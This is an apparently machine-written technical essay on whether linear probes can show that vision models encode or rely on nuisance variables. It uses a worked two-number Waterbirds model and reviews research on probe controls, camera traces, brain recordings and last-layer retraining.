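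Even a network that outputs an estimate of the light may not use it to estimate the surface's reflectance. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, trained a network to produce two images from one grey-scale picture, one of the surfaces' reflectance and one of the light falling on them. When they removed the shadows on the floor, the network estimated that a shaded cube and a brightly lit one were under about the same light, and it gave the patch on the lit cube much too high a reflectance. The first error may have caused the second, but the two would occur together even if neither output depended on the other, because the training also penalised the network whenever its two outputs, multiplied together, failed to reproduce the picture. If the lit patch sends a signal of 60 and the network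 estimates the light as 75 instead of 120, it has to estimate the reflectance as 0.8 instead of 0.5 to avoid the penalty.

This network depended mostly on shadows and shading, while people depended mostly on contrast with the immediate surroundings. Another version, trained on images from a more realistic renderer, learned to use the extra graininess that such software leaves in dimly lit areas, a cue that would be useless in a photograph. To find out whether any of these networks uses an internal estimate of the light, researchers would have to change that estimate without changing the image, and see whether the network's estimates of surface colour also change.

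## What can a linear probe prove about a nuisance variable?

A linear probe can prove that a layer encodes a nuisance variable, but not that the rest of the network uses it. If the probe fails, the variable may still affect the output, although under strict conditions a failure rules out one kind of effect. Both claims follow from a two-variable model that can be worked out by hand.

### One representation, several heads

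Let s be the kind of bird in a photograph (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and n the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). The representation is

h = s a + n b + noise

The vector a is the direction in which the kind of bird moves the representation, and b is the direction in which the background moves it. The noise stands for everything else that varies between photographs, such as the bird's pose. The head computes w·h and answers "waterbird" when the result is positive. Multiplying out gives

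w·h = s (w·a) + n (w·b) + w·noise

so moving a bird from land to water changes the output by 2 w·b. In this model, that is the background's entire effect on the output.

The accuracy of a probe for the background depends on b and the noise, but not on w. Suppose a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 1), so that the first number carries the bird and the second carries the background, and the noise on each number has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second number is then +1 or −1 plus noise. Its sign gives the background unless the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time, so the probe is right 97.7% of the time, whatever head the model has.

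The head w = (1, 0) ignores the background and makes about one error in 30,000 photographs. The head w = (1, 1) adds the two numbers, so its output is 3 or −3 plus noise when the bird and the background agree, and 1 or −1 plus noise when they conflict. The addition also raises the standard deviation of the noise to 0.71, so this head gets about 8% of the conflicting photographs wrong and almost none of the others. If 95% of the test photographs agree, as in the Waterbirds training set, its overall error rate is 0.4%.

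The lower half of the table covers a representation in which the background also affects the first number, so b = (1, 1). This is like the earlier example of units that detect webbed feet but also respond a little to ripples.

| b | Head w | w·b | Probe for background | Errors when bird and background agree | Errors when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 98% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
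| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 98% | 0.001% | 8% |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 98% | under 0.001% | 2% |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 98% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With b = (1, 1), the head that gives no weight to the second number depends on the background, while the head that gives it a large negative weight does not. An experimenter who knew only that the second number carries the background, and judged each head by its weight on that number, would get both cases wrong. Whether a head depends on the background is determined by w·b, which is computed from all the components of w and b.

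The probe's accuracy does limit how large the background's effect can be. The product w·b is at most the length of w times the length of b, and the noise in the output has a standard deviation of 0.5 times the length of w. Changing the background therefore shifts the output by at most 2|b|/0.5 standard deviations. The same ratio, |b|/0.5, determines how well a probe can tell land from water among birds of one kind. If the best possible probe is right 97.7% of the time, the shift can be anywhere from 0 to 4 standard deviations. If it is right only 60% of the time, the shift can't exceed about 0.5. A low score, if it is trustworthy, therefore rules out a large effect, but a high score doesn't show that there is any effect.

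A variable can affect a model's output without changing any of its answers. The head w = (1, 0.1) responds to the background, but it still makes fewer than one error in 10,000 photographs when bird and background conflict. In an extreme example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model gives the same answer every time, although the probed variable can be read exactly from one of its two output scores.

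### Background or bird?

A probe can predict the background in about 95% of the Waterbirds training photographs from the kind of bird alone, so it could reach that accuracy even if the representation were only s a + noise. That probe's accuracy would fall to 50% on a balanced set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Balancing the probe's training photographs as well as its test photographs is safer. If the representation contains both variables, a probe trained on data in which they are correlated may use a mixture of the two. This can happen because the mixture predicts the background better, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it can also happen when the background's own signal gives perfect accuracy. Their proof covers classifiers that put the boundary as far as possible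 from the nearest training example. Logistic regression, the usual method for linear probes, approaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate.

A noise-free example shows why. Each photograph has two numbers, the first for the bird and the second for the background. Photographs where the two agree are at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the conflicting ones, which happen to have slightly stronger backgrounds, are at (2, −1.5) and (−2, 1.5). The sign of the second number always gives the right background, and the nearest photographs are 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that adds 0.125 times the first number to the second is also right on every photograph, but the nearest ones are 1.24 units from its boundary. Training therefore favours a probe that gives some weight to the bird. On new photographs with faint backgrounds, that probe would tend to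 predict water for waterbirds.

Balancing the kinds of bird removes only the correlation that the experimenter knows about. Water backgrounds might also be bluer or brighter, and a probe that responds to blueness would pass the balanced test. The same problem arises in language research. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for a word's grammatical category may instead depend on which word it is. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training sets. A successful probe still shows that the layer carries information correlated with the label, but the label may describe that information poorly.

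### When the nuisance affects each class differently

A probe can also miss a nuisance variable that changes the output. Suppose the second number carries the product s × n instead of n, so that the four combinations, before noise, are:

- waterbird on water: (2, 1)
- waterbird on land: (2, −1)
- landbird on water: (−2, −1)
- landbird on land: (−2, 1)

The two water points average (0, 0), and so do the two land points, so a logistic-regression probe trained on both kinds of bird together learns zero weights and scores at chance. But the output of the head w = (1, 1) is s(2 + n) plus noise, which is 3 or −3 on water and 1 or −1 on land. This head misclassifies about 8% of each kind of bird on land and almost none on water.

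Here a land background weakens the evidence for both answers, as fog might, without pushing the output towards either, so this is not reliance in the sense used so far. Dimming the light does the same to some colour signals. If L − M is 20 for a reddish surface and −20 for a greenish one, halving the light changes these values to 10 and −10, and their average stays at zero.

Training a separate probe for each kind of bird solves the problem. Among waterbirds, a positive second number means water, and among landbirds it means land. Each probe is right 97.7% of the time. Giving a single linear probe the kind of bird as an extra input would not be enough, because the two kinds need opposite weights on the second number and the extra input only shifts the boundary for each kind.

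A nonlinear probe could also recover the background here, by comparing the signs of the two numbers. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this fails too, in which the representation keeps only the product and each variable is equally likely to take either value. The product is then statistically independent of the background, so no probe of any kind can recover the background from it. Anyone who also knows the kind of bird can work out the background from the product.

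He and colleagues found hidden information of this kind in real representations. They edited a vision model's representations of chest X-rays so that a linear probe on the same images could not detect which patients had a chest tube. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random image with the tube above a random image without it, was exactly 0.5, which is chance level. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier that also received the diagnosis reached an AUROC of 0.771 on new images. Much of that came from nonlinear structure, since a linear classifier reached only 0.606.

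### What a failed probe rules out

Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that all linear probes for a variable fail if and only if the representation has the same mean for every value of that variable. A probe fails in this sense if its average loss is no lower than that of the best constant guess. The result holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the one that logistic regression minimises.

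For one half of the proof, suppose the groups share a mean. Because the predictor is linear, its average output over all photographs with water backgrounds equals its output at their mean, and the same holds for the other group. The average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average output (Jensen's inequality), so replacing every photograph with its group's mean can't increase the loss. Since the means are equal, the predictor would then give the same output for every photograph, so it can't do better than a constant guess. For the other half, suppose the means differ. Tilting the constant guess slightly towards the difference between the means then lowers the loss. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't limit a linear classifier to 50% accuracy. In the product example without noise, a boundary placed by hand to cut off one of the four points gets 75% right, but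 ordinary training would not find it.

The theorem is useful because the head is linear too. If waterbirds have the same mean representation on land and on water, w·h has the same average for waterbirds on both, whatever w is, and likewise for landbirds. So if a probe truly fails within each class at the layer that feeds the head, the background cannot shift the average output for either kind of bird. If the probe fails only when tested on all birds together, the guarantee covers only the average over all birds. In the product example, that average was zero, but the error rate still depended on the background.

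Even within a class, the background can change the spread of the output. Suppose a cluttered background leaves the mean of the first number at 2 or −2 but triples its noise, from 0.5 to 1.5. The head w = (1, 0) then misclassifies 9% of the birds on cluttered backgrounds, compared with 0.003% on plain ones, even though a linear probe for clutter would fail.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a two-class head's answer cannot leak a variable that linear probes cannot recover, but that the answers of a head with more classes can leak it completely. Suppose the representation is a single number h, which is 0 on land and either 2 or −2, equally often, on water, so that both means are 0. A head that scores its three answers as −h − 1, 0 and h − 1 picks the middle answer for every photograph on land and one of the outer answers for every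 photograph on water.

On correlated data, a probe at chance can be a bad sign. If the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs, with equal numbers of each kind, the mean representation is 0.9a + b on water and −(0.9a + b) on land. These are equal only if b = −0.9a, so the background must push the representation in the opposite direction from the bird it usually accompanies. With a = (2, 0), the head w = (1, 0) would then compute 2s − 1.8n. On the common photographs, its output would be only 0.2 or −0.2 plus noise, and it would get about a third of them wrong. He and colleagues proved more generally that when the task and the nuisance are correlated, a representation that keeps any linear signal about the task cannot have the same mean for every value of the nuisance both overall and within each class.

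All these guarantees are weaker at earlier layers, because the layers that follow are not linear. In the product example, a later layer could compute |h₁ + 2h₂|, where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers. Two units of the most common kind, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, can compute this. Before noise, it equals 4 for every photograph on water and 0 for every photograph on land, so a linear probe that failed at one layer would succeed at the next. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a mild real case in a model trained on nested brackets. A small neural network decoded the model's first layer about 6 percentage points more accurately than a linear probe did, and the information became more linear in deeper layers.

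### Whether the probe could have found it

These results concern the true means, but an experimenter has only a sample. With few photographs and many numbers per photograph, a probe can miss a real difference or seem to find one that doesn't exist. A linear probe on d numbers can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 photographs, unless their representations lie in a special arrangement. The last representation in a ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers, and Waterbirds has only 1,113 training photographs of waterbirds, 56 of them on land. A probe trained on those waterbirds could fit random labels perfectly, so only its score on new photographs is evidence of a real difference.

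In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) worked out how large the false signal can be. They studied language models, but the mathematics applies to any two groups. They measure separation as the distance between the groups' means, divided by the spread within each group. This separation is 4 in the bird model. The ordinary estimate was 3.24 for 300 examples of 768 numbers each with no true difference between the groups, which would correspond to a probe with about 95% accuracy. The estimate fell to 0.50 when they estimated the difference between the means separately on two halves of the data and combined the results.

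Hai and Li also give a formula for how much new data a probe needs before its failure to detect a separation is conclusive. An 80% chance of detecting a separation of 0.5, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 100 test examples. A separation of 0.2 requires about 650. The formula gives minimum figures because it assumes that the probe has already found the best direction. They argue that an auditor with fewer examples should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

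Repeating the analysis on different splits of the same data does not add independent evidence. When Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise and treated five such repeats as independent, it produced false positives in 22% to 37% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

A low score can also mean that the nuisance is perfectly encoded but rarely visible. Suppose hospitals stamp their mark on only 30% of their X-rays, and nothing else identifies the hospital. If a probe compares one image from each of two hospitals, it has to guess only when neither has a mark, which happens in 49% of pairs. Its AUROC is therefore at most about 0.755, and Hai and Li show that a nonlinear probe can do no better under the assumptions of their model. Here the score reflects a strong trace of the hospital in some images, but a weak trace in every image could produce the same score.

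One direct check is whether the probe can find information known to be present. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends planting a signal of known size before interpreting a failure. In the bird model, this would mean labelling the photographs at random, adding a short vector to the representations of those with one label, and testing how short the vector can be before the probe misses it. Some of that paper's probes did not train reliably, so their failures could not show whether the information was present. *Before the Choice* (2026) used a known property as a positive control. The probe's score for it rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the number of training examples grew from about 218 to 852, so failing to find another property with 218 examples would have been weak evidence that it was absent.

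### How much of the score is the probe's own work?

A probe more powerful than a linear one may succeed because of its own power instead of the representation, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out for probes that can approximate any function. For example, the pixels of a photograph already encode the background, and a large enough network trained on them could learn to recognise it. A nonlinear probe is therefore most useful for testing whether information is absent, and a linear one for testing whether the information is in a form that a linear head could use.

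In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, using representations from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

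A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity and prefer probes with a large gap. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and left accuracy on the real task almost unchanged.

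Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Part of the first layer's advantage may be that word identity is easier to read there. For photographs, an experimenter could give each bird species a random label. If a probe learned those labels well, a probe trained to predict the background might also be memorising which species usually appear on water.

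*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best model for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the control score comes entirely from the probe. Its own method scored 74% on the random labels, although other tests had suggested it was highly selective. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes random labels easier to learn, so the control score partly reflects the representation.

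Another baseline is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but it mixes the pixels in so many ways that a linear probe can often find a useful combination. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any variable that changes smoothly with the image. In the paper's simulation with two hidden variables, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for near-perfect recovery.

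Real networks are not always wide enough for this to explain a probe's success. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, for the positions of people and animals in simple drawings. The probe explained 88% of the variation in position for the trained model and 33% for a random copy. Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the random copy's figure to 66%, so a badly tuned baseline can make training look more important than it was. If the trained network scores higher than the random one on a nuisance variable, training has made that variable easier for a linear probe to read. A lower score means that training has removed some of the information or moved it into a form the probe can't use.

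Kutluozen and colleagues also measured how much of the representation's variation the positions could explain. In the trained model they explained only 18%, although the probe could recover them well. So a nuisance variable can be easy to decode and still account for little of the representation's variation. It could nevertheless have a large effect on the output, because the head may put large weights on directions in which the representation varies little.

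## Do trained vision models discard nuisance variables or keep them?

Trained vision models usually keep some information about nuisance variables, although training often makes it harder to decode with a linear probe. How much remains depends on the training objective, how directly the pixels reflect the variable, and which layer is probed. There are theoretical reasons to expect models to discard nuisance variables, and others to expect models to keep them.

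### The argument for discarding

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, argued that networks tend to lose nuisance information as a by-product of learning their task. Their argument uses mutual information, I(a; b), the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero only if a and b are independent. A representation z is invariant to a nuisance variable n when I(z; n) = 0. No probe of any kind could then predict n from z better than chance, so this condition is much stricter than the failure of a linear probe.

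Suppose the representation keeps everything the image reveals about the answer. Achille and Soatto prove that in this case

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

The right-hand side is the representation's information about the image, minus the information needed for the answer. If half the photographs show waterbirds and every photograph makes the kind of bird clear, the answer takes 1 bit. A representation with 6 bits about the photograph can then hold at most 5 bits about the background, the light or any other nuisance. Achille and Soatto also prove that the bound is nearly exact for at least one nuisance. A representation that is invariant to every nuisance can therefore hold only about 1 bit, the kind of bird.

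They explain why a representation would shrink by the limited information in the weights. Adding random noise to the weights during training limits how much information about the training data they can store, and it also makes each layer's output less precise. They argue that ordinary training has a similar effect, because it favours weight settings that tolerate small errors, and such settings take less information to specify.

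To test this, Achille and Soatto trained classifiers on handwritten digits with ten small squares scattered over each one. The pattern of squares was the nuisance, n. A second network judged whether a representation z and a pattern belonged together, which gave an estimate of I(z; n), the information z contains about the pattern. As they allowed less information in the weights, this estimate fell, while the information about the digit stayed the same. They warn that the quality of the estimate is not guaranteed.

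The theory defines a nuisance as independent of the answer, so it leaves out the cases that worry people most, spurious cues such as the background in Waterbirds. It also depends on noise, but most trained networks run without any. A noiseless network that gives every image a different representation has, strictly speaking, discarded no information, even if no practical probe could recover the nuisance.

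### The argument for keeping

A classifier's training loss depends only on the output of its head. In the earlier representation (s, b), a head that uses only s produces the same output whether or not b is present, so removing b does not directly lower the loss.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, make a similar point about models that learn from captioned images. CLIP, the best-known of these, learned by contrastive training, which pulls an image's representation towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions. This rewards the model for keeping whatever the image and caption share, but doesn't limit what else the image's representation contains. If two photographs of a dog have the same caption, their representations can still encode differences in the colour of the light.

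Some training methods reward a model for keeping nuisance variables. A model trained to reconstruct its input needs to record the light, because the light affects every pixel. Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers, one for the object with a variance of 1 and one for the light with a variance of 9, and the model can store only one of them. The average squared error is 9 if it stores the object and 1 if it stores the light, so it reconstructs the image better by discarding the object.

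*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) contrasts reconstruction with latent prediction, in which a model predicts the representation of a missing or future part of its input instead of the pixels. Noise that is new in every frame does not help a model predict the next frame. In a simple simulation with strong random distractors, the latent-prediction models filtered out the distractors, while the reconstruction models' representations collapsed.

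Many nuisance variables are easy to predict, so latent prediction does little to make a model discard them. A lamp's colour, for example, usually stays the same from one frame to the next and from one half of a photograph to the other. In Ernst and colleagues' experiment with coloured cubes, the spotlights changed with every frame, and the network lost much of its information about them. If the lights had stayed the same, matching successive frames would not have trained the network to discard that information.

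### What survives training on simple images

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how training changes the information in a network. They made images that combined ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the images by one of these features, which made the other two nuisance variables, and then trained linear probes to decode all three. Seven values of each feature appeared in training, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

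Even before training, a probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Shape was harder to read, and texture was the hardest. Training made the target feature easier to read, unless the probe could already read it perfectly, and made the nuisance features harder to read. But probes could still read the nuisance features better than chance after training.

In AlexNet, the nuisance variables also became harder to decode from layer to layer near the output. Training explains only part of this decline, because it occurred in the untrained network too. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed AlexNet's last hidden layers to 29 units each, and they left open what effect that width had.

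Training can make a feature harder to decode even when that feature is useful. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape, and in two AlexNet layers shape was harder to decode than before training. When the two features were shape and texture, the networks represented shape better. In both cases, the better-represented feature was the one that was easier to decode from an untrained network.

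Hermann and Lampinen ran another experiment with lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each list contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard one that depended on a nonlinear combination of the inputs. A probe could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but it could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes were little better at reading the hard feature when the network wasn't using it. So decoding a variable may be better evidence that the network uses it if the variable takes several steps to compute than if it is obvious in the input. The colour of the light is often obvious in the input, at least when it tints the whole image.

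### Captions that leave something out

Almudévar and colleagues tested whether contrastive training removes information that captions never mention. They used three sets of synthetic images in which properties such as colour and size varied independently. Instead of a caption, they paired each image with a list of all but one of its properties. They then measured the percentage of the uncertainty about the missing property that a linear probe could remove. In the table, the first figure is for a small convolutional network and the second is for a small vision transformer, which lets every patch of the image interact with every other.

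| Missing property | DSprites | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 16.1 / 2.8 | 12.4 / 2.8 | 8.5 / 1.1 |
| Shape | 77.1 / 64.9 | 10.3 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 8.7 |
| Size | 66.3 / 30.7 | 37.8 / 20.8 | 7.2 / 6.9 |
| Object colour | – | 68.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 53.5 |

Both networks retained enough information about the object's colour to remove more than half the uncertainty about it, even though this information didn't help them in training. Almost no information about location remained, especially in the transformer. But the reduction in uncertainty about shape ranged from about 7% to 77% depending on the images used, so that choice can matter as much as the choice of variable.

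Deeper networks and networks trained with a higher temperature tended to remove more of the missing property. The temperature is the number by which the contrastive loss divides its similarity scores. A low temperature magnifies small differences between images, which may reward a network for keeping details that distinguish them.

Almudévar and colleagues also added a penalty for any difference between an image's representation and that of its list. With the temperature fixed, stronger penalties removed more of the nuisance, along with some of the information on the list. When training could adjust the temperature, stronger penalties led to lower temperatures, and the strongest left about as much of the nuisance as no penalty. A penalty on nuisance information can therefore fail if training can compensate by adjusting another parameter, so its effect is worth checking with a probe.

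### Traces of the camera

Models trained on photographs also keep information that people can barely see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 models, including image-text models such as CLIP, classifiers trained on labelled images, and self-supervised models, which learn from images alone. They compressed each photograph with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random so that the photograph's subject could not reveal the setting. They did the same for sharpening and resizing, with three settings each. Linear probes on some of the image-text models identified the setting with over 80% accuracy for all three kinds of processing, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. The self-supervised models generally encoded these settings least.

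Camera make is harder to test, because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each image, which stopped the models recognising its subject, and trained and tested the probes on images from different photographers. Probes on every image-text model still identified the make more than 20% of the time, and some passed 30%. Guessing among the nine makes would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was higher on uncovered photographs, where the probe could also use the subject.

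These traces affect which images a model treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, usually once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each photograph to search for its partner. Some vision models almost always found the partner when the other photographs being searched came from the same type of camera as the partner. When those photographs came from the same type of camera as the search photograph instead, one of these models succeeded less than 85% of the time.

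Compression had a similar effect on a classifier that labels a photograph by finding the most similar stored ones. In the most sensitive models, accuracy dropped substantially when the stored photographs of the right class had a different compression setting from the test photograph and those of all other classes had the same setting as the test photograph. When settings were assigned at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. Both tests compare whole representations, so every nuisance variable the model has kept can influence the result. A trained head could give no weight to the directions that encode the camera, so these results do not show that a classifier with a head would make the same errors.

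### Why the traces survive

One reason is that camera settings correlate with what people photograph. For example, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that photographs with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. To test whether such correlations matter, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They then recompressed the training photographs, some with their class's setting and the rest with a random one, and varied the share that received their class's setting.

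When compression was unrelated to class in the training images, a probe on a trained ResNet-50 identified the compression with close to chance accuracy. The probe did better on a network trained on the original photographs, where compression and class are weakly correlated, and its accuracy rose further as the experimenters strengthened the correlation. Probes for resizing and camera make also improved, although the experimenters had not tied either to class. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine detail in general.

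In the synthetic images, by contrast, colour survived without any useful correlation. The difference is probably that colour is obvious and compression is faint. A network with random weights already passes on colour, so removing it takes some training pressure, whereas compression traces tend to fade unless fine detail is useful for the network's task.

The result also depends on which layer is probed. Stojnić and colleagues probed ResNet-50 after each of its five blocks. However they had trained the network, compression was easy to read after the second block and easier after the third. In later blocks it became harder to read in the network trained on the original photographs, but kept getting easier in the one trained with a strong link between compression and class.

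Augmentation, or randomly altering the training images, can remove much of this information. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey. These alterations greatly reduced the probes' accuracy for image processing, and reduced it less consistently for camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues found large reductions for both in ResNet-50. Blurring alone reduced accuracy for processing but had little effect on accuracy for camera settings.

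Augmentation probably matters most in self-supervised training that rewards a model for giving two views of the same photograph similar representations. Two crops of a photograph share the camera and usually the light, so a model can use both to match them. Randomly recolouring the crops makes tint less reliable for matching. This would help explain why DINOv2, which uses such alterations, is among the least sensitive models. But augmentation isn't the only cause, because Ramos and colleagues note that SigLIP, another image-text model, encodes less about compression than its relatives without using heavy augmentation.

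### Position and pose in the primate brain

The primate brain keeps information about an object besides its identity. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, found that position, size and pose become easier to read linearly in later visual areas. In inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the pathway that includes V1 and V4, decoding matched human performance. A hierarchical network model reproduced the pattern. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* (2022) reports that networks trained only to categorise objects also represent their locations, much as the human brain does.

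IT can hold information about position in a more usable form than the retina does, though it can't contain more of that information than the retina sends. To find the position of a dog in a cluttered garden, a visual system first has to separate the dog from the garden, so recognising objects and locating them require much of the same processing. Identifying a compression setting doesn't require this separation, which may be why the setting becomes harder to decode in late layers while position becomes easier. Position is also a nuisance only for naming the dog, since an animal that wants to catch or avoid the dog needs to know where it is.

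Lindsey and Issa measured separately how far a representation ignores a variable and how far it keeps that variable out of the way of others:

invariance = 1 − (variance due to the variable) ÷ (variance due to all variables)

factorisation = 1 − (part of the variable's variance in directions that the others use) ÷ (variance due to the variable)

Suppose changes of background produce 4 of 10 units of variance, and 1 of those 4 lies in directions in which other variables also produce variance. Invariance is then 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, and factorisation is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In recordings from 128 sites each in V4 and IT, both measures were higher in IT.

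Lindsey and Issa altered the recorded data to test whether factorisation matters for decoding. They rotated the average responses to 64 objects into the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. This left invariance unchanged, but a decoder became much worse at identifying the objects. A linear readout of IT therefore benefits from factorisation as well as invariance, though altering recorded data can't show how the brain reads the signal.

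They also tested a wide range of networks on 4,000 images that varied in background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. Trained networks had higher factorisation than a random ResNet-50 for all four variables. Their invariance was usually higher than the random network's for background and lighting, but lower for pose and viewpoint. Networks with more factorised representations also tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans. Invariance to background and lighting was also associated with better predictions, but invariance to pose and viewpoint was not. These correlations don't show that making a network more factorised would make it more like a brain.

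### Light, cameras and background objects

The lighting result is less informative about the illuminant than it sounds. Lindsey and Issa changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole picture, whereas a real change of light also moves shadows and alters the signal from each surface differently. They kept their changes within the standard limits for augmentation in self-supervised training, so some of their networks had already been trained to ignore almost exactly these changes. A probe can also read a variable that accounts for little of the variance, as with position in DINOv3, so a high invariance score doesn't mean that the information has gone.

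Results from real cameras suggest that vision models keep information related to brightness. Ramos and colleagues probed their models on images that another team had rephotographed with different exposure times, apertures and sensor sensitivities, all of which can change a picture's brightness. The probes identified the settings well above chance for every type of model, including the self-supervised ones. The range of settings was wide, so some of the differences may have been easy to see.

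The light and the camera affect the whole image, which may help preserve information about them. ResNet-50 divides a standard image into a grid of 49 positions and averages its activity over them just before the head. Suppose a tint adds 1 unit to some channel at every position, and each position has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging leaves the signal at 1 and cuts the noise to 1/7, so the signal is 7 times the noise. A boat in the background that adds 1 unit at only two positions has an average signal of 2/49, or about 0.04, which is less than a third of the noise.

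The synthetic images fit this account, since colour survived much better than location, but they are weak evidence because colour is also easier to read in the first place. A background can be either kind of nuisance. The forest or lake behind a bird in Waterbirds fills most of the picture, so it should survive averaging much as a tint does, while a single boat might not. The boat could still survive if the network had a channel that responded strongly to boats and hardly at all to anything else. Training a network to name many kinds of object should encourage such channels, because an object in the background of one photograph can be the correct label for another.

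## When a spurious cue can be decoded, does the model rely on it?

A model doesn't necessarily rely on a spurious cue that can be decoded from it, as the two-number model of the bird photographs showed. The clearest demonstration in a real vision model comes from last-layer retraining, which gives a trained network a new head and leaves the rest unchanged.

### A new head on the same representation

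Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds in the usual way. They then replaced its head with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set of held-out photographs in which the four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

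The representation was the same with either head, so any probe for the background would have scored the same. In Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, a probe of this kind identified the background with about 91% accuracy on the combination where it did worst. It would be impossible to tell from that figure alone which of the two heads the network had.

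The old head relied on the background much as the earlier table describes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. The same network correctly classified at least 93.7% of each kind of bird on plain grey backgrounds. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 94% on grey, but only 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background in the normal test set. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their heads gave the background too much weight.

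Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the new head lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, with each combination weighted by how common it was in training. Under that weighting, the background indicates the correct class 95% of the time, so a head that ignores it discards useful evidence.

Training methods designed to prevent reliance also seem to work largely through the head. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the combination where that loss is highest. Izmailov and colleagues found that it reached 90.6% on the worst combination, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. When they gave both networks new heads fitted to balanced data, the scores were 90.0% and 91.1% respectively, so group DRO had not made the kind of bird any easier to decode.

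### How far a new head can go

The improvement from refitting the head depends on the balanced data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of rare to common combinations in the data used to train the network and in the data used to retrain the head. Retraining helped substantially only when the head's data were better balanced than the network's. The algebra of the two-number model predicts this, because when the background is correlated with the bird in the head's data, using the background improves the fit.

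Waterbirds is also an easy test, because ImageNet pretraining already gives networks many useful features for recognising birds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a balanced head to a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, and it scored 88.2% on the worst combination. The gain is much smaller without pretraining. In Chew and Wang (2026), *Deep Attention Reweighting*, a new head raised the score of a smaller, randomly initialised network from 67.4% to only 73.3%.

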